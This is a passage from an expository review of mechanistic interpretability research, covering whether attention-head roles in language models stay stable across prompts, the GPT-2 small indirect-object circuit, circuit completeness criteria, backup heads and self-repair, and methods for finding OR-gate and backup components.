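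Most heads are harder to classify. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) used 102,400 queries to sort the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the attention, excluding attention to the "sink", a position that absorbs unneeded attention. This is a reason to doubt that each head has one of these twelve roles. But the researchers chose the categories, and a head could follow one rule that spans several of them. The share of attention also doesn't measure how much each operation affects the output.

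Researchers usually find an attention head by testing it on one task, then name it after that task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this practice, partly because heads have several functions. A name such as "repeated-token head" describes what the head did on the prompts used to find it, but the head may do something else on other prompts.

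### Rewording the prompt

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a known circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts that should have made it fail. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". According to the published explanation, the circuit suppresses any name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. The researchers inserted "Mary was happy", so that both names occurred twice. In another variant, "Mary" occurred three times. They generated 200 prompts of each type.

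The explanation predicts failure on prompts with two or three Marys, but the model still favoured the right name on both. Its margin was 3.48 nats on the original prompts, 2.12 with two Marys and 1.23 with three. The circuit run alone did better than the whole model on these variants, with margins of 2.72 and 3.17. The researchers traced this to how they had isolated the circuit. They had ablated every connection outside it, including those that carry information about the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Because only the repeated "John" still reached those heads, the ablation itself steered the circuit towards the right answer.

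They then searched for a new circuit for each variant. Both new circuits contained all 26 components of the original one and no others. They added only ten connections for each extra "Mary", which raised the total from 110 to 120 and 130. These circuits recovered a little over three quarters of the model's margin. The change is mostly rerouting, with the same heads handling information from more positions. The result also shows that descriptions of individual heads can remain accurate in a new context even when the algorithm that researchers built from them does not.

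Circuits that contain the same heads can still differ in the inputs those heads receive. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did, one prompt at a time. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect object identification fell into two groups, depending on which of the two names came first. Head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero) copied the recipient's name in both groups, but the inputs that directed its attention differed so much between the groups that their cosine similarity was negative.

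When the recipient came second in the opening pair of names, four heads marked that name as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 used the mark to find it. When the recipient came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about parallel structure. Head 9.9 kept its role while the parts upstream of it supplied different signals, a form of substitution. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by sentence wording instead of name order. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive.

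### The same heads in different tasks

Circuits for different tasks often overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings of this kind. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. Dutta and colleagues found that heads identified for one reasoning subtask in Llama-2 7B retained over 90% accuracy on the others. In translation models, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found a few heads that helped with several grammatical phenomena and language directions. A shared head could be doing the same thing in each task or something different.

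In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) followed shared heads across tasks and measured whether they helped or hurt. Wang gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and had them label a fifth. For example, the hidden rule might be that pairs with a sum above seven are labelled A. Wang selected heads that were sensitive to the labels in the examples and sorted them into "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which oppose it.

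Removing the cancellers raised the margin by 0.13 to 0.29 nats and accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on 500 new prompts per setting. Cancellers found on one family of rules also opposed the right answer on the other, so their role was stable across these tasks, which share a format but differ in the rule.

The cancellers' role was less stable on a vocabulary task. One group of cancellers in Pythia-410M supported the right answer when the model had to give antonyms, and removing the group lowered that answer's logit by 1.56. The same group still opposed the right answer when the model had to name capital cities. This is the clearest sign of a role change among these studies, if "role" means helping or hurting. It is weaker evidence that the heads perform a new operation, since one operation can help with antonyms and hurt with number rules. The models also did poorly on the number tasks,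 with 55% to 61% accuracy where guessing would give about 50%.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts constant and changed the task. Their prompts stated whether each of three connections existed between the points A, B and C. One instruction asked whether A connects to B, and another asked whether B connects to C. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also switched the task without changing the text, by adding a fixed vector to the activations in an early layer. Each model then gave the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed.

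The same heads now responded to a different fact. In one of Gemma's heads, the second fact's share of the response rose by 97 percentage points. The head's role may have changed, or it may follow a single rule of reading whichever fact the task requires, in which case only the information routed through it changed.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. It used versions of the two models that the researchers had fine-tuned on graph tasks, and the question was whether two connections were both present. The researchers made an identical change to one head's output in two contexts. A later head's response was 1.40 times as strong in Gemma, and 1.53 times in Qwen, when the fact in question could affect the answer as when it could not. Since the change was identical, the difference lies in how the rest of the network used the earlier head's output. A description of that head's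 role could still hold in both contexts if it covered only what the head reads and writes, but a description that included its effect on later parts would also have to specify the context.

How much the context matters varies between models. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one, using a relationship estimated for the current task. Compared with averaging the relationships for the two tasks, this reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. They estimated the relationships afresh for every prompt, so they have not yet shown that the relationships carry over to new prompts. Restoring either of two key heads to its output before the task switch undid less than 2% of the switch's effect on the margin, so many other parts must be involved.

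### When other heads seem to take over

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether attention heads that respond to evidence in one setting also do so in another. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and asked it to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference between the words. The researchers looked for the heads behind this shift separately in four arrangements: all Bs first, all Cs first, alternating symbols, and random order.

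Ablating between one and twelve heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift, depending on the arrangement. Ablating the same heads removed 61% to 84% of the shift for pairs of counts that weren't used to choose the heads. In three of the four arrangements, replacing only the content that representative heads copied scored 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 means reproducing the shift exactly. Replacing only their attention patterns scored 0.12 to 0.35. So in these arrangements the heads mostly received new content at this step, with little change in where they attended.

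In a harder test, Li and colleagues chose eight heads for one arrangement and patched them in another. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 0 is no better than leaving the model alone. When the answer words were changed to "cat" and "dog", the original heads removed 38% of the shift, while heads chosen for those words removed 64%. Both results suggest that substitution is at least part of the explanation.

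A head's influence can also depend on the position of the token. The heads that Li and colleagues found at the end of the prompt had almost no influence when the researchers intervened on them at the symbols' positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that standard methods for finding circuits miss such differences because they treat a component as equally relevant at every position. Its method scores connections separately by position and matches corresponding stretches of text in prompts of different lengths. The resulting circuits gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness. A head that matters at some positions but not others can still have a single role if the description of that role includes where it applies.

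However, finding different parts in different contexts doesn't by itself establish substitution. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that required copying a word from earlier in the text, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but there was no reliable sign that the models were computing anything different. Connections that the search found for only one frequency band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they improved it on their own band.

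The researchers also checked that their tests could detect real substitution. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for a memorised answer. Ablations showed that six of these models used different components for each cue, and the circuits reflected the difference. The arrangements of Bs and Cs may also involve real substitution, but we can't tell from the low transfer scores, because Li and colleagues' method could also have produced them by choosing different members of one larger group.

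### Moving a head's output to another prompt

If a head represents "add these numbers", moving its output into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model towards addition. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) compared this test with three weaker ones. Ablating a head shows whether it is necessary. A simple classifier shows whether its activations contain information about the task. Restoring the head's own output after an ablation shows whether this repairs the damage in the same prompt.

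Quirke tested versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with seven to eight billion parameters on problems involving arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For clock times in Qwen, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage from ablating that head alone. Classifiers could also decode information about the task from the heads Quirke selected. On this evidence, many researchers would say the leading head helps choose the calculation.

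The transfer test contradicted that interpretation. Moving the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but moving in the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338 nats. The patch therefore carried general information about the prompt, not anything specific to addition. The other heads and groups of heads that had passed the repair test also failed to transfer a calculation, and for most of them the effect was close to zero or in the wrong direction.

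These results don't prove that the heads changed roles. The Qwen head may have one stable role, maintaining general information about the prompt, in which case the description "selects addition" was always wrong. The test may also be too weak. In Qwen, inserting a known task vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Quirke ran the full test on only about eight of the fifteen model-problem combinations, and concludes that a transferable state might still exist in parts he did not test.

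Li and colleagues had more success with transfer when they kept the same heads and changed the task. They chose eight heads using sequences of symbols with yes-or-no answers, then ablated them on language prompts. Each prompt contained sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, from 77.2%, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for heads chosen on language prompts. Some of the heads' influence therefore carried over, but Li and colleagues could not determine whether these heads weigh evidence in both tasks or only help to produce "yes" and "no".

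### Predicting a role in new contexts

These results suggest that every claim about a part's role should meet the standard for organising principles, which is to predict what the part will do in new contexts before any intervention, including the direction and approximate size of the effect. The new contexts should vary the features that caused problems above, such as word order, answer words and the task itself. Researchers also need controls, because a patch can change an answer without carrying the computation they attribute to it.

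One way to score a claim is to compare its errors with those of a simple guess. Let $e_c$ be the part's measured effect in a new context $c$, $\hat e_c$ the effect that the claim predicts, and $\bar e$ the part's average effect in the contexts that researchers used to find it. Then

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (e_c - \hat e_c)^2}{\sum_c (e_c - \bar e)^2}.$$

A perfect claim scores 1, and a claim that does no better than guessing the old average every time scores 0.

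Suppose researchers discovered the imaginary colour head using only the prompts that end with "The cup is" and "The hat is". Its effects there were +1.78 and −1.78, which average 0. They then add the instruction to repeat the last colour and test both endings again. The claim that the head "copies the colour of the object just named" still predicts +1.78 and −1.78, but the effect is now −1.78 both times. The squared errors add up to 12.7 for the claim and 6.3 for a guess of 0, so $R = -1$, and the claim is less accurate than assuming that the head has no effect.

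Adding the exception "unless an instruction asks for the last colour" raises the score to 1. But the researchers would have added it after seeing the results, so they would need to test it on other instructions, objects and word orders.

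## Complete circuits and backup components

Even if researchers describe every part of a circuit correctly, they may have missed other parts that can do the same work. These gaps are hard to detect because a missing part may make no difference until something else stops working. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Researchers still use these criteria, including to judge Gao and Gao's 2026 circuit.

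### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ a circuit within it. Let $F(C)$ be the average margin on the task's prompts after researchers ablate everything outside $C$. For a set of parts $K$, $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those parts.

- **Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- **Completeness** requires the two to stay alike under damage. Whichever parts $K$ of the circuit researchers remove from both, the gap between them, $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$, has to stay small. This gap is called the incompleteness score.
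- **Minimality** requires every part to matter under some condition. For each part $v$ in $C$, there should be a set $K$ of other parts in $C$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

Suppose part A does a task, and part B does it only if A is missing. Let $F$ be 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails.

| Parts removed ($K$) | Whole model | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
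|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | B is not in this circuit | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | B is not in this circuit | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful because it scores 1, as the model does. But when A is removed, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 1, so {A} is incomplete. The circuit {A, B} matches the model in every row.

The circuit containing both A and B is also minimal. Removing B alone changes nothing, but the definition allows researchers to remove A first, and removing B then makes a difference of 1. A part that never affects the output would make no difference whichever set $K$ of other parts they removed first, so a circuit containing such a part could be complete but not minimal.

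The table would look the same if A and B both worked all the time and either alone was enough. Wang and colleagues' own example was of this kind, with two identical paths feeding into an OR operation. The criteria therefore cannot distinguish a dormant backup from a part that contributes in normal use. Researchers have to measure what B contributes while A is intact to tell them apart.

### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

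Wang and colleagues developed the criteria while studying indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". As far as they knew in 2022, theirs was the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model from end to end. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small favoured the right name 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 nats over all prompts.

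"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen destination while holding the other heads fixed. The replacement activations came from prompts with the same structure but three unrelated names. This identified the heads that most affect the answer directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

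| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the text and steer the name movers away from "John" |
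| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Help to supply the answer when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names by passing a name's representation directly through each head's value and output weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers apply the same operation with the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which limits its loss when those predictions are wrong.

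The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") send the name movers two signals, one about which name was repeated and one about where it first occurred. The researchers patched in outputs that reversed or scrambled each signal and found that the margin was roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, while $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is intact, scrambled or reversed. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The mechanism mainly targets a position in the text, although "suppress the repeated name" is a fair summary of the result.

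In this circuit, the induction heads' output unexpectedly serves mainly as a pointer to the first "John", rather than as a prediction of the next token. The heads may perform the same operation as when they predict the next token, with later heads using the result differently.

### Where completeness failed

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the right name and one of the negative heads switched to supporting it. The researchers selected eight heads whose effect exceeded a threshold and called them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to an occurrence of "John".

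With the backups included, the circuit's margin was 0.46 nats below the model's, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads passed only narrowly. Each head changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$.

Completeness was harder to establish. When Wang and colleagues removed ten random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time, the circuit and the model still behaved similarly. They then built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that most increased the difference between the two. This produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09 nats, or 87% of the original margin. The sets contained heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain why these combinations mattered.

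Faithfulness is not enough to judge a circuit by, because it can favour an incomplete one. A smaller circuit left out the backup and negative heads and some of the others, yet its margin was only 0.1 nats from the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them quickly showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

Nobody has checked every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, because there are $2^{26}$, or about 67 million. At one second per subset, the check would take two years. Each additional head doubles the time, so a circuit of 40 heads would take about 35,000 years. The version of this circuit that Nainani and colleagues used has 110 connections, which have about $10^{33}$ subsets.

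Random sampling can easily miss a failure that depends on a particular combination of heads. Suppose a failure appears only when three particular heads are missing and eight others are present. Only one subset in $2^{11}$, or 2,048, meets that condition, so ten random subsets would almost certainly miss it. Finding one bad subset proves that a circuit is incomplete, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complete unless every subset has been checked.

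### Self-repair

Backup behaviour also occurs outside GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, and the total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers' outputs can change as a result.

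For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, because later layers made up some of the loss. Without this compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also break later steps. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more than before. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

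Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness. DeepMind trained its model without dropout and still found backups, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training updates occasionally break components, which creates a natural form of dropout.

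In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text per model. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In several model families, the model partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

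Part of this repair needs no backup at all. The normalisation step before the logits divides the residual stream by a scale that depends on the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation, and $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

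$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the scale falls by enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they present this as a rough guide. Rescaling multiplies the wrong answer's logit by the same factor, so it changes the margin less. With a margin of 3.56 nats, a 2% rescaling restores only 0.07 nats.

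Some self-repair also comes from neurons that oppose earlier components. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons can account for much of this effect, but they vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

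Attention heads can also compensate for missing components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the negative heads in the indirect object circuit by replacing their input from the name movers with activations from a prompt about other people. The heads had been attending mainly to the right name, but after the replacement they attended about equally to both names. So when the name movers are missing, the negative heads no longer single out the right name for suppression, and its margin over the other name recovers somewhat.

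In the remaining kind of repair, other heads take over a missing head's work. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components correct the errors left in the residual stream's current prediction, a view they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, a head that could copy "Mary" would not do so if an earlier head already had. They also note that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against a general version of the hypothesis.

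These three kinds of repair affect localisation differently. Rescaling and opposing neurons are consistent with fixed roles, because one rule can describe what they do before and after the ablation. A list of only the parts active in the undamaged model can still include them. A true backup substitutes for the ablated part, and such a list can omit it entirely.

### Why common searches miss parts

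Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that corrupting parts and restoring them can lead to different conclusions about which ones matter. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed this into a general analysis of how connections combine. Two inputs form an AND gate if both are necessary, an OR gate if either is enough, and an ADDER gate if each contributes its own share.

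| Gate | Corrupt one input in a normal run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect lost | No change |
| OR | No change | Effect restored |
| ADDER | Part of the effect lost | Part of the effect restored |

Most methods for finding circuits use corruption, so they find AND and ADDER gates but have trouble with OR gates. If an OR gate has inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$, a method that tests connections in turn might corrupt $A_1$ first and discard it because the output doesn't change. Corrupting $A_2$ then does change the output, because $A_1$ is already gone, so the method keeps $A_2$. Testing them in the opposite order would keep $A_1$ instead. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients in the normal run can miss both.

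Chen and colleagues therefore run two searches, one by corruption and one by restoration, keep the same number of connections in each, and combine the results. Connections that only corruption finds belong to AND gates, those that only restoration finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER gates will look like AND or OR gates.

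They tried the combined method in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, comparisons between years, and agreement between nouns and pronouns. Its circuits were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found by corruption alone, but removing them damaged the model more. Its circuits also varied less between runs. With one search method, circuits of 5,000 connections differed from each other by about 510 fewer connections, on average, when found by the combined method than when found by corruption alone. Some of the disagreement between circuits that pass the same test may therefore come from arbitrary choices within OR gates.

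In the indirect object circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads from the same class, while the AND gates usually joined heads from different classes. This fits the idea that heads of one class can substitute for each other, while the steps of the algorithm depend on one another.

Chen and colleagues test completeness by removing the whole circuit and measuring how badly the rest of the model performs. This is much easier than checking every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, as Wang and colleagues' definition requires, but it covers only the case $K = C$. A circuit that contains only one input of each AND gate can also pass the test, because removing that input is enough to break the gate.

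The original indirect object circuit scores poorly even on that one subset. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of heads with their outputs on prompts about other people. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68 nats, but replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 1 nat more. The other 118 heads therefore lower the margin when the circuit's heads are replaced, which gives an incompleteness score of about 1 nat for $K = C$.

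Real heads are rarely perfect AND or OR gates, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how far they depart from simple addition. Let $Y_{11}$ be the margin in the normal run, $Y_{00}$ the margin in the corrupted run, $Y_{10}$ the margin when only the head under study has its normal output, and $Y_{01}$ the margin when everything except that head does. The interaction is

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

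Corrupting the head in a normal run measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, and restoring it in a corrupted run measures $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$. The first difference minus the second is $I$. For a pure OR gate, $Y_{11}$, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ are 1 and $Y_{00}$ is 0, so $I = -1$. For an AND gate, only $Y_{11}$ is 1, so $I = 1$. For an ADDER gate, $I = 0$, so the two experiments measure the same effect.

The known heads behave as this analysis predicts. The backup name movers score low under corruption because of negative interactions, while duplicate token and previous token heads score near zero under restoration because they matter only when other heads are working. Across all heads in GPT-2 medium, the rankings from the two experiments correlated at only 0.15 on this task. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.51 when the corrupted prompts had unrelated names and 0.92 when they only swapped the two names.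 A ranking of heads by importance therefore depends on the choice of experiment and prompts as well as on the model.

### Recovering backups

Even a combined search can miss a part like B in the toy case. B outputs nothing useful while A is working, so corrupting B has no effect, and neither does restoring B's normal output in a corrupted run. An OR gate whose inputs both work all the time does not have this problem.

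Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Suppose the output is $q + (1-q)b$, where $q$ is 1 if the main part works and 0 if it does not, and $b$ is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is not. When $q = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is, so its derivative with respect to $b$ is 0 and ablating the backup has no effect. An irrelevant part can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so no score based on these measurements of single parts in the undamaged model can distinguish the two. When $q = 0$, the output equals $b$, so ablating the backup changes the output but ablating the irrelevant part does not.

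Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once after removing a known set of main parts, $S$. A candidate's score is

$$\text{score}_u(S) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present}),$$

where $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when candidate $u$ is ablated. In the toy case, B scores $1 - 0 = 1$ and an irrelevant part scores 0. A part that matters equally in both conditions also scores 0, which keeps generally important heads from crowding out the backups. Although a candidate may interact with any combination of parts in $S$, the method needs only two runs per candidate, since removing $S$ all at once captures the total of those interactions.

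Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best standard attribution method scored 66.5% on the undamaged model, and scoring heads only after the removal reached 75.8%. A method that looks for heads that are active together, without removing any, scored 93%, but removing the heads it chose matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely. Some heads outside the list were mixed in with the backups at the top of Gong and colleagues' ranking. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

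The selected heads also contribute some of the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues fixed the outputs of the eight highest-scoring heads at their values in the undamaged model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90 nats. Doing the same with the documented backups lowered it by 0.57 nats, and with random heads by 0.27 nats on average, with a wide spread.

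The completeness test compared how far the margin fell in the circuit and in the whole model when the name movers were removed. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47 nats. Adding the eight selected heads reduced the difference to 0.24, about half its original size. Adding eight random heads instead gave a difference of 0.50, and Wang and colleagues' full circuit gave 0.30. The test removed only one of the many possible subsets of heads.

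Scoring heads only after the removal gave an even smaller difference, 0.18 nats, but the heads it selected matched the known backups less closely. When Gong and colleagues removed these heads along with the name movers, the model's output differed more from its output after removing the documented backups. A circuit can therefore score well on a completeness test with the wrong components, as it can on a faithfulness test.

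Evidence beyond this circuit is mixed. In 12 tests on four kinds of heads, the scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, circuits completed with the heads the method chose did better than those completed with random heads, but they did better than those completed with each model's next strongest induction heads in only five. Researchers must also name the main parts first, so the method can find backups only for mechanisms they already know.

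Some circuits seem to lack a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits for animacy (the distinction between living and non-living things) in four models, removed them, and searched again. The new circuits recovered almost none of the models' performance. This is evidence against a compact backup that the same search could find, but the search might have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections.

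### How the method changes the score

All these scores depend on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its mean over prompts that contained three different names, which preserved the information that a name should come next. Their 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between names, and the circuit does not explain why the model outputs a name at all.

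*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test with other reasonable settings. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. Ablating at every position, instead of only where the circuit description allowed it, lowered the score. Replacing outputs with those from a single other prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with a mean. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The setting closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies connections and positions, had a median score well above 100%.

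A circuit's score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose a model has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and a circuit has margins of 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives $2.25/2.5 = 90\%$. Dividing on each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gives $(75\% + 150\%)/2 = 112.5\%$. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and applying the second to their circuit gives a substantially higher score.

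In this example, the circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other, but neither average shows this. The real circuit's average also hides wide variation between individual prompts. A few outliers reach tens of thousands of per cent, and scores are higher when the repeated name comes first in the opening pair. Franco and colleagues later found that the order of the names also changes which signals direct a name mover's attention. The spread across prompts matters at least as much as the average for an account meant to hold in every context.

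The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct, as well as the score a circuit receives. One example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a compiler generated its weights from a written program. At each position, it computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's signal with zero destroys the information and breaks the model, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the connection can be left out. Both circuits are correct, but they explain different things. Anyone who claims to have localised a behaviour should therefore state what the explanation takes for granted, especially the reference value that replaces the ablated signal.

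### Whether backups belong in the explanation

Backups may seem irrelevant to how a model normally works. McGrath and colleagues note that self-repair protects against damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input would produce, so some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment. On this view, Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is too strict, because a circuit that reproduces the intact model's behaviour on every prompt in the stated range would explain that behaviour, whatever happens after someone removes three heads.

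According to Gong and colleagues, the name movers' backups already contribute 0.57 nats to the margin in the undamaged model, and this rises to 1.68 when the name movers are missing. Rushing and Nanda report that some of the backups also copy names in more general text, and that the backups started copying names there too when given the input that the name movers normally read. "Backup" therefore describes these heads' role in one family of prompts, and they may copy names in other prompts without any damage to the model.

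Some compensation also appears to be part of normal processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The number of corrections per token also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. If a layer normally cancels part of an earlier contribution, ablating that contribution will also remove the cancellation, which looks like self-repair. However, this does not show that dormant backups are common, and the pattern was absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup name movers.

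Whether an explanation should include a backup therefore depends on the range of inputs it is meant to cover. If the name movers produce the answer on every prompt in that range, an explanation of the intact model needs to include the backups only for what they contribute on those prompts. If the name movers are inactive on some prompts and the backups produce the answer instead, leaving out the backups is a mistake even if nobody ever ablates part of the model. Researchers could look for such prompts in ordinary text by selecting cases where the model copies the right name even though the name movers contribute little, then testing whether ablating the backups changes the answer. This would also avoid checking 67 million subsets, most of which may not match any state that an input produces.

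## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

If researchers found a circuit that included every backup and passed every completeness test they could run, they would probably call it "the" circuit for the behaviour. They would be assuming uniqueness, which means that no other circuit could have done as well and that the behaviour has only one correct localisation.

The assumption that a behaviour has only one explanation can fail in three ways. Several circuits may pass the same test, which leaves the location uncertain. One circuit may fit several algorithms, so that researchers know where the computation happens but not what it is. Several ways of dividing up the network, such as into heads or into neurons, may also work equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind would single out one value for it. If the only evidence about two numbers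 is that they add up to ten, the numbers are not identifiable, however precisely the total is measured.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

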